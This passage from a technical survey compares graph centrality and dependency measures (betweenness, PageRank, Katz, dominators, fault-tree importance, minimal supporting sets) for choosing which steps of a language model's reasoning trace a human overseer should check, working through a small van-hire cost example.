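Freeman and colleagues doubted that people in social networks use only the shortest paths. Newman, in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, adds that nothing guides a rumour along the best route, so it more likely wanders. The objection to using only shortest paths is stronger for a derivation, which has to use all its premises, however many steps they take to establish.

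The shortest paths from P to A go through the rental or the insurance, and then through S8. This pair therefore adds nothing to the betweenness of the fuel steps, even though the total depends on the fuel cost. Their betweenness comes from shorter paths within the trace, which matter less for checking whether the answer is right.

#### The effect of one extra edge

Suppose the annotator thinks the total depends directly on the distance and adds an edge from S3 to S8. This is a shortcut error, since the distance affects the total only through the fuel cost. Before the change, 20 pairs of nodes had at least one step between them on their shortest paths, and the new edge changes the routes for four of these pairs. The shortest path between S3 and A no longer passes through S6 or S7, so S6 falls from 4 to 2 and S7 from 8 to 6. S3 now ranks above S6, so betweenness passes the second test only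 because of the mistake in the graph.

Betweenness can be much more sensitive to a single added edge in longer traces. In a simple chain of 100 steps, the 50th has 49 steps before it and 50 after it, so its betweenness is 49 × 50 = 2,450. If the annotator adds an edge from step 49 to step 51, the shortest paths between the earlier and later steps all skip step 50, and its betweenness drops to zero. Its search path count stays at 1, while the total number of paths from the first step to the last rises to 2.

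Segarra and Ribeiro (2014), in *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs*, prove that betweenness is neither stable nor continuous. A tiny change in an edge's weight can make a score jump, because it can change which of two nearly equal routes is shorter. These jumps matter if the weights come from an annotator's confidence, which is unlikely to be exact. Degree, closeness (based on a node's distance from the others) and eigenvector centrality (based on the scores of its neighbours) are all stable by the paper's definition. Segarra and Ribeiro also propose a stable version of betweenness, which was more robust to noise in their experiments.

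The annotation prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* and the rule in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* would both rule out the edge from S3 to S8. The rule also keeps only one of S5 and S6 as a premise of S7. If it drops S6, the betweenness of S6 is zero and the score passes both tests. If it drops S5, S6 keeps its 4 points and the score fails both tests.

Correct edges can distort betweenness as much as wrong ones. If the graph includes the edges from P to S4, S5 and S6, P reaches every fuel step without going through S3, so S3's betweenness falls from 4 to 0. Betweenness would then give an overseer of the second version no reason to look at the step with the mistake.

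### Flow and random-walk betweenness

Two well-known variants drop the restriction to shortest paths. Freeman and colleagues proposed flow betweenness, which treats edges as pipes of limited capacity. For each pair of nodes, one finds the largest flow the network can carry from one to the other and how much of it must pass through a given node. That node's score is the sum of these amounts over all pairs.

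Flow betweenness equals the original betweenness measure on graphs without cycles, but this result doesn't help with a dependency graph because it ignores the direction of edges. A branch that splits and rejoins therefore counts as a cycle, even when all its arrows point forward.

With a capacity of 1 on every edge of the van-hire graph, S3 scores 5, and S2 and S6 score 1 each. This is an improvement because S3 now ranks above the check and S2 no longer ranks below it. The variant is also less sensitive to the shortcut from S3 to S8, which changes only S7's score, from 9 to 7.

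S2 still can't score higher than S6, because the calculation treats both merge nodes alike. The largest flow from P to S8 is 3 units, one of which must pass through S2. The largest flow from S3 to S7 is 2 units, one of which must pass through S6. Capacities can't represent the fact that only S8 needs all of its inputs. The scores also depend on the definition. Newman describes flow betweenness as the most flow that could pass through a node, rather than the amount that must. Under that definition, S2 scores 2, S3 and S6 tie at 6, and the improvement disappears.

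Newman's own measure, random-walk betweenness, is based on a message that moves to a random neighbour at each step until it reaches its target. A node scores highly if many such walks pass through it, not counting back-and-forth movement that cancels out. Newman's main example has two groups that connect through two people, A and B, and a third person, C, who provides a detour between them. Shortest-path betweenness gives C 0.200, the same as an ordinary group member. Random-walk betweenness gives C 0.333, against 0.269 for an ordinary member. In a real network of sexual contacts, the two measures were closely correlated (r² = 0.923), so the choice between them mattered mainly for a few nodes.

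Newman's walker can go along an edge in either direction, but a walker on a dependency graph should follow the arrows. *Random Walk Fundamental Tensor and Its Applications to Network Analysis* (2018) shows that in a network with no two-way links, a node's random-walk betweenness is proportional to how often an endless walk visits it. A walk through a trace ends at the answer, so one has to add an edge from A back to P to make it endless. A step's score is then proportional to the chance that a walk from P passes through it before reaching A.

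The next table compares the three measures on the original graph and on the graph with the edges from P to S4, S5 and S6.

| Measure | 12 edges: S2 | S3 | S6 | 15 edges: S2 | S3 | S6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path betweenness | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Flow betweenness | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Random walk from P to A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

On the 12-edge graph, the random walk passes both tests. A third of the walks reach S3, where they divide equally between S4 and S6, so the check gets half as many visits as S2 or S3. It is partly luck that this count seems right for a redundant step, because the walk also divides at P, where the model needs all three branches. With 15 edges, more walks reach S6 than either S2 or S3, and the measure fails both tests.

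Random walks are probably the best of the three options, and their computing time is manageable. Newman's matrix method takes time proportional to *n*³ on a sparse network of *n* nodes, and could handle about 10,000 nodes on an ordinary computer of the time. But none of these measures passes either test on the 15-edge graph, which is arguably the more faithful record of what each step uses.

### Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and pooled graphs

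Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) used betweenness in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* to study how reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning change a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching correct answers, while supervised fine-tuning here means training it to imitate traces from a stronger reasoning model. At each of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), they tested a base model, versions trained with each method alone, and a version trained with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

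Each model made 256 attempts at every problem in three sets of competition mathematics problems. The researchers turned each sentence into a vector and sorted the vectors into 2,000 clusters, which became the nodes. An edge connects two clusters if a sentence from one came directly after a sentence from the other. For each model and problem, the researchers pooled the 256 attempts into one graph and ranked its nodes by visit frequency, degree and betweenness.

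All three scores fell roughly exponentially with rank. The researchers measured the steepness of the fall by fitting

log₁₀ X(R) = α − βR

where X(R) is the score of the node at rank R and β is the decay rate. Reinforcement learning made the decay about 2.5 times as steep, while fine-tuning reduced it to about a third. To see what this means, imagine a base model whose scores fall tenfold over 100 ranks. After reinforcement learning they would fall tenfold over 40 ranks, and after fine-tuning over 300.

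The direction of the result seems robust. It held when Matsutani and colleagues used 1,000 or 3,000 clusters, a different distance measure, or a different embedding model, and when they kept only the 10 or 20 closest links at each node. The 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern on programming problems.

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning concentrates the functions of reasoning in fewer steps, and that fine-tuning spreads them across more. The conclusion about reinforcement learning fits their finding that it makes a model's attempts less varied. On one set of problems, the smallest base model produced an average of 4.4 distinct correct attempts and 88.2 distinct incorrect ones per problem, compared with 3.3 and 46.1 for the model with reinforcement learning. Attempts that resemble one another more will visit the same clusters more often.

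The results for the fine-tuned models are harder to interpret because these models also wrote much longer responses. A longer response has more chances to visit uncommon clusters, which could flatten the ranking even if the model's way of reasoning had not changed. The researchers also note that they did not control for differences in training data.

The study is decent evidence that training affects how concentrated a model's reasoning is across many attempts. It doesn't show that an overseer should check the high-betweenness steps in a single trace. The decay rate describes the shape of a whole distribution, so it would be the same if the highest and lowest nodes swapped places. Each node is also a cluster of similar sentences rather than a particular step. One cluster contains remarks such as "Wow, this is getting messy", and another contains interim summaries from different models.

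The edges record only which sentence came next, so a cluster can have high betweenness because many attempts pass through it on the way to other clusters. A stock phrase that introduces a new calculation could have high betweenness for this reason, even though removing it from one attempt might not change the answer.

Matsutani and colleagues suggest applying reinforcement learning only to hub or central steps, or rewarding models according to graph measures. It would be sensible to first check whether these steps affect the answer. One could match steps from high- and low-betweenness clusters by position in the trace and compare their advantage as Du and colleagues measure it.

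## PageRank and related recursive scores

The random walk from the problem to the answer did best of the betweenness measures. PageRank is also based on a random walk, but this walk can start at any node and stop at any point. Larry Page and colleagues devised it in the late 1990s to rank web pages by importance. The score is recursive, because a page scores higher when high-scoring pages link to it.

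### PageRank, Katz centrality and damping

The PageRank of a node *v* is

x(v) = (1 − d) + d Σ x(u)/k(u)

where the sum covers every node *u* with an edge to *v*, and k(u) is the number of edges leaving *u*. The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85 for web pages. Every node then starts with 0.15 and passes on 85% of its total in equal shares. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) explains a simplified version without damping, in which a page's score is the chance of finding someone there who keeps clicking on random links. With damping, this person gets bored with probability 0.15 at each page and jumps to a random one.

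Katz centrality, which Leo Katz proposed in 1953, is similar but doesn't divide a node's score among its edges:

x(v) = 1 + α Σ x(u)

Here α has the same role as *d*. Katz centrality counts paths but gives less weight to longer ones, since a path of *m* edges adds αᵐ to the score. If α is 1, a node's score is the number of paths that end there. Reversing the edges gives the number that start there, and the product of the two counts is the node pair count (SPNP) from main path analysis.

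On the web, damping stops a score from circulating forever around a cycle, and Katz centrality converges only if α is small enough. A DAG has no cycles, so neither problem arises. Walker, Xie and colleagues note in *Ranking Scientific Publications Using a Simple Model of Network Traffic* that the matrix of a citation network without loops has only zero eigenvalues. The sum therefore ends at the length of the longest path, which is six edges in the van-hire graph, and converges for any damping factor.

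The absence of cycles also makes both scores easy to compute. Like path counts, they take one pass through the steps in the order the model wrote them, or in reverse order if scores flow from uses back to premises. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* builds its graph by choosing each step's parents in order, so forward Katz scores could be computed while the model is still writing. Forward PageRank scores could not be final until the trace is complete, because each new use of a step changes the shares that step has already passed on.

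Damping still controls how far influence travels. After ten edges, a damping factor of 0.85 leaves about 20% of a score, while the factor of 0.5 usually used for citations leaves only 0.1%. Walker and colleagues fitted their model to citation data, and the best settings implied that a typical reader follows a chain of about two papers, including the first. It is less clear why influence should fade in a derivation, since a wrong number at the start can do as much damage as one just before the answer.

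#### Sinks

A sink has no outgoing edge to pass its score along. The simplest solution is to let the score leave the graph, as in the formulas above. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016), in *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, instead share it equally among all nodes. Both methods give the same ranking, because sharing the score multiplies every node's score by the same factor.

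Adding an edge from the answer back to the problem changes the forward PageRank scores. In the van-hire graph with *d* = 0.85, S2 and S3 would both score 0.65 and S6 only 0.43, so forward PageRank would pass both tests. The result resembles that of the random walk in the previous section, and forward PageRank also fails both tests if the graph includes the edges from P to S4, S5 and S6.

### Two directions, two rankings

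In citation studies, a citing paper passes score to the papers it cites. Similarly, a step in a trace passes score to the premises it uses. Passing score in the opposite direction is just as easy to compute but means something different. The first two score columns use ordinary PageRank with *d* = 0.85. In the other two, all the score starts at the answer, as explained below.

| Step | Premise to use | Use to premise | PageRank from the answer | Katz from the answer |
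|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, rental | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| S2, insurance | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| S3, distance | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| S4, fuel needed | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| S5, cost of that fuel | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| S6, check | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| S7, fuel cost | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| S8, total | 1.02 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When score flows from a premise to the steps that use it, steps that draw on a lot of earlier work score highest, with S8 first and S7 second. An overseer might want to read these steps as summaries, but they are correct given their inputs in both versions of the trace. The ranking fails both tests because S2 and S3 score lower than S6.

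When score flows from each step to the premises it uses, the steps that a lot of later work depends on score highest. S3 has by far the highest score, so an overseer would quickly find the wrong distance in the second version. The insurance error in the first version is harder to find, because S2 again scores lower than S6. S2 ties for the lowest score among the eight steps in both directions, so averaging the two scores wouldn't help.

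#### Why sharing penalises joint premises

Dividing a page's score among its links works well for the web, where a link from a page with a thousand others is a weak recommendation, but less well for premises. S8 depends on the rental, the insurance and the fuel cost, yet each receives only a third of the score S8 passes back. If the hire had ten charges, each would receive a tenth, even though a mistake in any of them would still make the total wrong. S4 scores 0.36 largely because it is the only premise of S5 and so receives all of the score S5 passes back.

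In the other direction, PageRank divides a step's score among its uses, although a fact doesn't become less useful when the model reuses it. Katz centrality avoids both problems by giving every neighbour the full amount. But it also gives the full amount to alternatives such as S5 and S6, and it can't distinguish them from joint premises. If every node starts with the same score, Katz centrality ranks S6 above S2 in both directions for any positive α, because the fuel branch is longer.

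### Restarting at the answer or at a suspicious step

Personalised PageRank replaces the equal starting amounts with a chosen distribution. *Completion by Comprehension* (2025), which selects context for a code-writing model, always restarts the walk at the function to be completed, so importance falls with distance from it.

If the walk restarts at the answer and moves from each step to its premises, a step's score measures how much the answer draws on it. The table scales the scores so that the answer has a score of 1. A step's score is then the probability that a walk back from the answer reaches it, if the walk chooses premises at random and stops with probability 0.15 at each node. S2 scores 0.24, S3 0.16 and S6 0.10, so this version of PageRank passes both tests. Abandoned attempts score zero, as they do on SPC. Ordinary PageRank gives every step a starting amount, and steps in an abandoned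 attempt pass some of theirs back, so a long failed attempt raises the score of the step where it began.

Katz centrality from the answer also passes, and it is less sensitive to the annotator's choices. If the graph includes the edges from P to S4, S5 and S6, PageRank divides the score of each fuel step between two premises, and S3 falls to 0.06, below S6, but the Katz scores of all eight steps stay the same. However, S3 ranks above S6 only if the damping factor α is greater than about 0.62.

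This is the best result so far, but S2 beats S6 only because it is two edges from the answer and S6 is three. If the model had added the rental and insurance to get 156 and then added the fuel, the insurance would be just as necessary, but S2 would also be three edges away and both versions of the score would give S2 and S6 a tie.

An overseer who doubts a particular step can restart the walk there. If the fuel cost in S7 looks too low, a backward walk from S7 gives S3 a PageRank score of 0.67, S5 and S6 0.43 each, and S4 0.36, which correctly suggests checking the distance in S3 first. A forward walk from a step known to be wrong identifies the later steps that may need correction. These seem the most natural uses of PageRank in oversight, because the overseer has already chosen a step and needs the graph only to trace what it depends on or affects.

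### Position bias

A score that can flow in only one direction tends to accumulate at one end. In a simple chain of steps, each using only the one before, the *k*th step has a forward PageRank of 1 − 0.85ᵏ. The first step scores 0.15, the tenth 0.80 and the fiftieth almost 1, and the ranking reverses if the score flows backward. All the steps are equally necessary to the conclusion, so the differences in score reflect only position.

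Restarting at the answer still biases the scores, now toward steps near the end, because all the score starts at the answer and shrinks by at least 15% with each edge it follows back. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in graphs of a model's attention, where early premises can get too little credit and tokens near the answer too much.

Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2015), in *Ranking nodes in growing networks*, studied position bias by simulating growing networks. In their model, nodes gradually become less able to attract links and less active in making them. PageRank favours old nodes if nodes stop making links before they stop attracting them, and recent nodes if the order is reversed. Papers cite others only when they are published but can attract citations for decades, so PageRank favours old papers. A step in a trace likewise draws on earlier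 steps only when the model writes it, so one would expect PageRank to favour early steps too.

The effect on ranking quality can be large. In a network of physics papers, PageRank correlated at only 0.19 with an estimate of each paper's appeal, compared with 0.49 for the citation count. The estimate is based on how quickly papers attract citations, which probably favors the citation count.

### Corrections from citation studies

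Walker and colleagues proposed CiteRank, which changes where the walk starts. Their reasoning was that researchers usually begin with a recent paper and follow its references back. A paper's starting weight therefore falls with its age:

ρ(i) = exp(−age(i)/τ)

T = ρ + dWρ + d²W²ρ + …

T contains the scores, and W is the matrix that divides each paper's score equally among its references. A small τ makes the walk start mostly from the newest papers. To choose τ and *d*, Walker and colleagues hid the newest 10% of papers and compared the scores of the rest with the citations they received from the hidden papers. The best fit had a τ of 2.6 years for physics journals and one year for high-energy physics preprints, with *d* close to 0.5 for both. This tests whether the score predicts attention in the near future, which is not quite the same as importance.

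Rescaled PageRank, from the 2016 paper by Mariani and colleagues, compares each paper with others of about the same age:

R(i) = (p(i) − μ(i))/σ(i)

where p(i) is the paper's PageRank, and μ(i) and σ(i) are the mean and standard deviation of PageRank among the roughly 1,000 papers published closest to it. A value of 2 means that the paper is two standard deviations above its contemporaries.

Mariani and colleagues tested both methods on 449,935 physics papers. They divided the papers into 40 age groups and counted how many from each group reached the top 1% of the ranking. Under PageRank, the oldest group had 4.6 times as many as an age-neutral ranking would give it, and the newest had none. Compared with a random ranking, the counts varied across groups 117 times as much under PageRank, 16 times as much under CiteRank and 1.5 times as much under rescaled PageRank.

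The rankings were also compared with an outside standard, a list of 87 papers that journal editors had chosen as milestones. Rescaled PageRank ranked these papers better than citation counts did at every age. CiteRank did slightly better than rescaled PageRank for the first six years after publication, then fell well behind. Ordinary PageRank did badly on young papers but caught up after 15 to 18 years.

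#### Whether the corrections suit a trace

Rescaling as published compares each node with about 1,000 others, far more than the average trace contains in the work of Bogdan and colleagues or Banfi and colleagues. A comparison window as large as the whole trace leaves the ranking unchanged, while a much smaller one makes the scores erratic. Mariani and colleagues found that with windows of 800 papers or fewer, some papers had hardly any well-cited papers in their comparison group.

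Suppose we compare each step's use-to-premise score in the van-hire trace with the scores of the steps just before and after it. S2 then gets −0.71 and S6 gets +0.71, although their original scores differ by only 0.02. S2 scores low because it happens to be next to S3. *Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias in a large citation network* (2017) compares papers only with others of similar age in the same field. The equivalent for traces would compare calculations only with other calculations and plans only with other plans, which would leave even fewer steps in each group.

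It might be better to compare a step with steps at the same relative position in other traces from the same model. A thousand traces would be plenty. This would work best for routine monitoring, where the overseer already has a large collection.

CiteRank is easier to transfer, since the only change is to measure age in steps instead of years. As its decay time τ shrinks, it approaches PageRank with restarts at the answer, and as τ grows, it approaches ordinary PageRank. But the overseer has no later citations for choosing τ. They could use resampled importance on a subset of traces instead, though the best value may well vary with trace length and problem type.

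It is also unclear how much of the bias to remove. Mariani and colleagues assume that important papers are equally likely to come from any period, which seems reasonable for a journal with steady standards. In a trace, however, an early mistake can affect more later steps, and early planning steps may matter more than late calculations. If so, a score that treated all positions equally would discard useful information. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) reports that in simulations, rescaling improved the ranking only where PageRank favoured nodes of a certain age.

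### PageRank on texts and arguments

Researchers applied PageRank to sentences long before reasoning models existed. TextRank and LexRank, both from 2004, treat each sentence of a document as a node and connect sentences with similar wording. The top-ranked sentences form a summary. The original evaluations mainly compared these summaries with ones written by people, which tests whether central sentences are representative but doesn't show whether the document's conclusion depends on them.

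Similarity is a poor substitute for dependence in a trace. Four of the eight steps in the van-hire trace are about fuel, so they would raise one another's scores, while the insurance would look like a side issue. Restatements would have the same effect on one another. Similarity also has no direction, so the graph can't show which of two linked steps is the premise.

Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, came closer to testing whether an argument needs its central sentences. To create essays with a missing premise or claim, they looked for sentences whose removal would harm the argument. They ran PageRank on an equal mixture of two graphs. One connected sentences by similarity, and the other gave each sentence a weight equal to the drop in the essay's predicted quality when they deleted it. They then removed the top-ranked candidate from each argument.

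People who assessed a sample of the results found evidence that the arguments had become weaker, though they still read about as naturally as the originals. This is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to centrality alone, because half of the mixture came from a deletion test. The essays were also by language learners, and their arguments are less tightly structured than a calculation.

In law, Sultan, Mardan and colleagues (2022), in *From Judgement's Premises Towards Key Points*, used a PageRank-based method to choose key points from 1,951 premises in 42 human rights judgments. They gave examples of the output but no measure of accuracy. One example matched a premise about freedom of expression with a key point about a prisoner's loss of liberty. The match seems to reflect shared legal phrasing, though they considered it a success. That key point covered 45 premises, the highest count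 across the three methods they compared.

### Recursive scores on a model's attention

Recent work on reasoning models has mostly applied recursive scores to attention, without annotators. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) uses the simplest version, which goes back only one edge and scores each step by the total attention it receives from the last token of the answer. If the model repeats a step, the later copy tends to receive more of the attention, whereas Lee and colleagues credit the earliest version when they draw dependency graphs by hand. A one-edge score can also miss a premise that affects the answer only through other steps.

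A language model stores data about every earlier token. To save memory, Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, discard the data for the least important tokens. They score importance by running personalised PageRank over the attention between tokens, which follows paths of several edges, and they give recent tokens extra starting weight. In a diagnostic test on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, these scores were better than direct attention at predicting which tokens would receive attention later.

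The method was also tested on long documents and on competition mathematics with written reasoning. Its gains over other methods were often small. On a set of long-document tasks, with half of the stored data removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.5 with this method and 47.1 with the best alternative. With 90% removed, an older method did better on Gemma-3-12B. The method is designed to preserve the model's original behavior, so a token that leads the model into an error should score as highly as one that keeps its reasoning correct.

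#### Rewards for individual steps

*AttnSR* (2026) comes closest to scoring whole steps from the answer. It trains agents that act in simulated environments, where each step is a message from the agent plus the environment's response. The final step has a relevance of 1, and relevance flows back along the attention between steps, multiplied by 0.85 at each edge. The method then corrects for closeness to the end:

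z(k) = norm(log a(k)) − 0.25 norm(exp(−(Δ − 1)/4))

Here a(k) is the relevance of step *k*, Δ is its distance from the final step, and "norm" subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation across the earlier steps. Unlike rescaled PageRank, this correction doesn't need a large group of neighbours, so it can work on a short trace, but someone has to choose its strength in advance.

The researchers used the result to divide a reward or penalty among the steps, depending on how well the agent did. On 274 household tasks, the trained agent's success rate rose from 91.2% to 97.1%. A simpler scheme that gave later steps steadily larger shares reached only 92.3%, so position alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But the simpler scheme also didn't reduce the reward when the attention pattern was unclear, and each method was trained only once. The gains on two other sets of tasks were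 not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers treat attention as a sign of relevance, not proof of causal contribution.

#### Flow from the question to the answer

Dong and colleagues try to remove the position bias at its source. They work with tokens, and the weight W(i, k) of an edge is the attention that token *k* pays to the earlier token *i*. They first calculate how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

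h(i) = Σ W(i, k) h(k)

with h equal to 1 at the answer. They then multiply each edge's weight by h(k)/h(i). The new weights leaving any token add up to 1, so nothing leaks into dead ends or fades with distance. Finally, they send one unit of flow from the question and record how much passes through each token.

If every edge has a weight of 1, h(i) is the number of paths from *i* to the answer, and the flow through a node equals its share of the search path count. The method is therefore a weighted version of main path analysis, and it also ties the insurance error with the redundant check.

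Dong and colleagues also tested whether high-scoring tokens affect the answer, which most work on PageRank doesn't do. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in grade-school math traces and had Qwen3-4B-Base regenerate the rest.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

This is good evidence that the flow is related to the answer. Flow scores are less useful for choosing what to read, because many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks and line breaks, where the model seems to collect information from the preceding text. When the researchers gave all the high-flow tokens more weight in training, average accuracy on mathematics rose from 37.1% to 39.4%. Giving more weight to only the punctuation and similar tokens raised it to 38.8%. *GraphGhost* (2025) ranks tokens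 by in-degree and PageRank in graphs traced from language models, and its top tokens also include "the" and the comma.

An overseer would have to combine the token scores into step scores. Adding them up would favour long steps, and averaging them would favour steps with a lot of punctuation. Dong and colleagues found that a few tokens carry most of the flow, and that training worked better when they used only the ranking of the scores instead of the exact values.

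## Steps the answer cannot do without

PageRank restarted at the answer ranked S2 above S6, but only because S2 is closer to the answer. A more direct approach is to find the steps the answer cannot do without. The nearest standard concept in graph theory is the dominator, which Reese Prosser introduced in 1959 to analyse flow diagrams.

### Dominators

A node *d* dominates a node *n* if every path from the source to *n* passes through *d*. Every node dominates itself. In a trace, the steps that dominate the answer are also cut nodes, meaning that removing any one of them leaves no path from the problem to the answer. Each one's search path count equals the total number of such paths in the original trace.

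Dominators are easy to compute in a DAG. Take the steps in the order the model wrote them. For each step, find the nodes that dominate all of its premises, and add the step itself. S5 has the dominators P, S3, S4 and S5, and S6 has P, S3 and S6. The two sets share P and S3, so the dominators of S7 are P, S3 and S7. (Graphs with cycles need repeated passes or a cleverer algorithm, such as the almost linear one that Thomas Lengauer and Robert Tarjan published in 1979.)

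The three premises of S8 have only P in common, so the answer's dominators are P, S8 and A. In the first version of the trace, an overseer who checked only S8 would find the addition correct and miss the insurance error in S2, even though the answer depends on S2. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "accumulation error" for a step like S8 that is valid in itself but rests on a wrong premise.

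Dominators miss S2 because they treat the edges into a step as alternatives, which suits programs better than arguments. Compilers use dominators to work out which parts of a program must run before others, and a running program reaches each junction by one route at a time. The path through the rental in S1 avoids S2, but it doesn't establish the total, which also needs the insurance and the fuel.

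Path counts rest on the same assumption, since Batagelj's formula adds the counts of a step's premises. Adding is right when the premises are alternatives, but when a step needs them together, their counts should be multiplied, because each way of deriving one premise can be combined with each way of deriving the others. S8 then has 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 derivations, one for each way of finding the fuel cost.

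### Marking joint premises and alternatives

A step's incoming edges can be joint premises, which it needs all together, or alternative derivations, any one of which is enough. An AND/OR graph marks each node as needing all of its inputs or any one of them. A directed hypergraph is more flexible because each of its edges runs from a set of premises to a conclusion. S8 has one such edge, from S1, S2 and S7 together. S7 has two, one from S5 and one from S6.

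The method for finding dominators now needs only a small change. Within a joint set, it combines everything that any of the premises needs. Across alternatives, it keeps only what all of them need. The fuel cost in S7 therefore needs S3, which both routes use, but not S4, S5 or S6. S8 needs S1, S2 and S7, along with everything they need. The necessary steps are S1, S2, S3, S7 and S8, and finding them still takes only one pass through the trace.

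This passes both van-hire tests because it counts S2 and S3 as necessary but not S6. It also handles the edges from P to S4, S5 and S6 that distorted several earlier scores. As long as the annotator marks P and S3 as joint premises of S4 and S6, those steps still need S3. A shortcut from S3 to S8 is also harmless if S3 joins S8's existing set of premises, since S8 already needed S3.

### Importance measures from fault trees

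Necessity is a yes-or-no property of a step. Engineers developed finer measures to decide which components of a rocket or reactor matter most. A fault tree shows which combinations of component failures would make a system fail. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) traces the method to American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s.

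*An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* calls the smallest combinations that cause failure minimal cut sets. The van-hire trace has seven. Each of the five necessary steps is a cut set on its own, and the other two are the pairs S4 with S6 and S5 with S6.

Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a measure of component importance in the late 1960s. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) defines it as the probability that the system fails if the component has failed, minus the probability that it fails if the component has not. The same difference in terms of success is

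B(i) = P(answer sound | step i sound) − P(answer sound | step i unsound)

Suppose that each of the eight steps is independently sound with probability 0.95, and that one sound derivation of the fuel cost is enough.

- **S6:** If S6 is sound, the answer needs only the five necessary steps to be sound, which has probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774. If S6 is unsound, it needs S4 and S5 as well, which has probability 0.95⁷ = 0.698. The difference before rounding is 0.075.
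- **S4 and S5:** S4 makes a difference only if S6 is unsound and S5 and the five necessary steps are sound. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.774 = 0.037. S5 has the same score.
- **Necessary steps:** If S2 is unsound, the answer cannot be sound. If S2 is sound, the answer also needs the other four necessary steps and at least one fuel route, which gives 0.95⁴ × 0.995 = 0.811. S1, S3, S7 and S8 have the same score.

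The table compares these figures with the path scores from earlier sections and with the share of the two derivations that use each step.

| Step | SPC | Betweenness | PageRank from the answer | Share of derivations | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, rental | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.811 |
| S2, insurance | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.811 |
| S3, distance | 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.811 |
| S4, fuel needed | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 1/2 | 0.037 |
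| S5, cost of that fuel | 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.037 |
| S6, check | 1 | 4 | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.075 |
| S7, fuel cost | 2 | 8 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.811 |
| S8, total | 4 | 8 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.811 |

S2 now scores almost eleven times as high as S6. This ratio doesn't depend on S2 being close to the answer. If the model had added the rental and insurance first, both steps' Birnbaum scores would fall by 5%.

S6 scores twice as high as S4 or S5 because the fuel cost can be derived from S6 alone, while the other route needs both S4 and S5. Several path scores favour steps on a longer branch. This score gives them less weight because a longer branch has more places to go wrong.

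The 95% figure is invented, but the scores rank in the same order for any reliability that all the steps share. Birnbaum also defined a structural version of the measure for when the reliabilities are unknown, which treats every combination of sound and unsound components as equally likely. For any one step, the other seven can be sound or unsound in 128 ways. A necessary step decides the outcome in five of these, S6 in three, and S4 and S5 in one each.

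The assumption that one sound fuel derivation suffices is more doubtful. If S5 gave 20 and S6 gave 2, the trace would contain a sound derivation, but the model might choose the wrong figure. S6 would then matter more than its score suggests.

### Mistakes that both derivations share

The two fuel calculations are not independent evidence, because both start from the distance in S3. Counting S3, the main calculation is sound with probability 0.95³ and the check with probability 0.95². If they were independent, the chance that both are unsound would be 1.4%. The true figure is 5.5%, because the distance has a 5% chance of being wrong, which would make both calculations unsound.

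This happens in the second version of the trace, where both calculations give 10. Their agreement is evidence that the model handled the 50 km correctly in S4, S5 and S6, but not that 50 km is right. Birnbaum importance accounts for this because S3 appears in the calculation once, as a step that both routes need.

Some shared causes of error are not in the graph. Engineers call the resulting errors common-cause failures, and the handbook by Stamatelatos and colleagues discusses them at length. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model misunderstands which fuel costs the customer has to pay, which would spoil both calculations. Even with the right distance, the chance that both are unsound would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. Shared mistakes seem quite likely in a reasoning trace, since the same model does the calculation and the check. Assuming independence therefore probably leads us to overestimate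 the value of checks and underestimate the importance of S4 and S5.

### Minimal supporting sets

Computer scientists studied similar questions in the 1970s and 1980s. A truth maintenance system, such as the one Jon Doyle described in 1979, records the reasons for each of a program's beliefs so that it can withdraw the conclusions that depended on an assumption if the program drops it. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores every minimal set of assumptions sufficient to derive each conclusion.

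*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same definition for language models. A minimal supporting set is a set of premises that entails the conclusion and has no smaller subset that also entails it. In the paper's example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. The PIN route uses premises 1, 4 and 6, the fingerprint route uses 2, 5 and 6, and the escort route uses 3 and 7. No premise is in all three sets, so the conclusion has strong support but no necessary premises.

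To find a step's supporting sets, one picks a supporting set for each of its joint premises and merges them, repeating this for every possible combination. One then adds the sets from any alternative derivations and discards any set that contains another. The steps necessary for the answer are those in all of its supporting sets. If each step in the van-hire trace counts as an assumption, the answer has two supporting sets. Both contain the five necessary steps, but one also has S4 and S5, while the other has S6.

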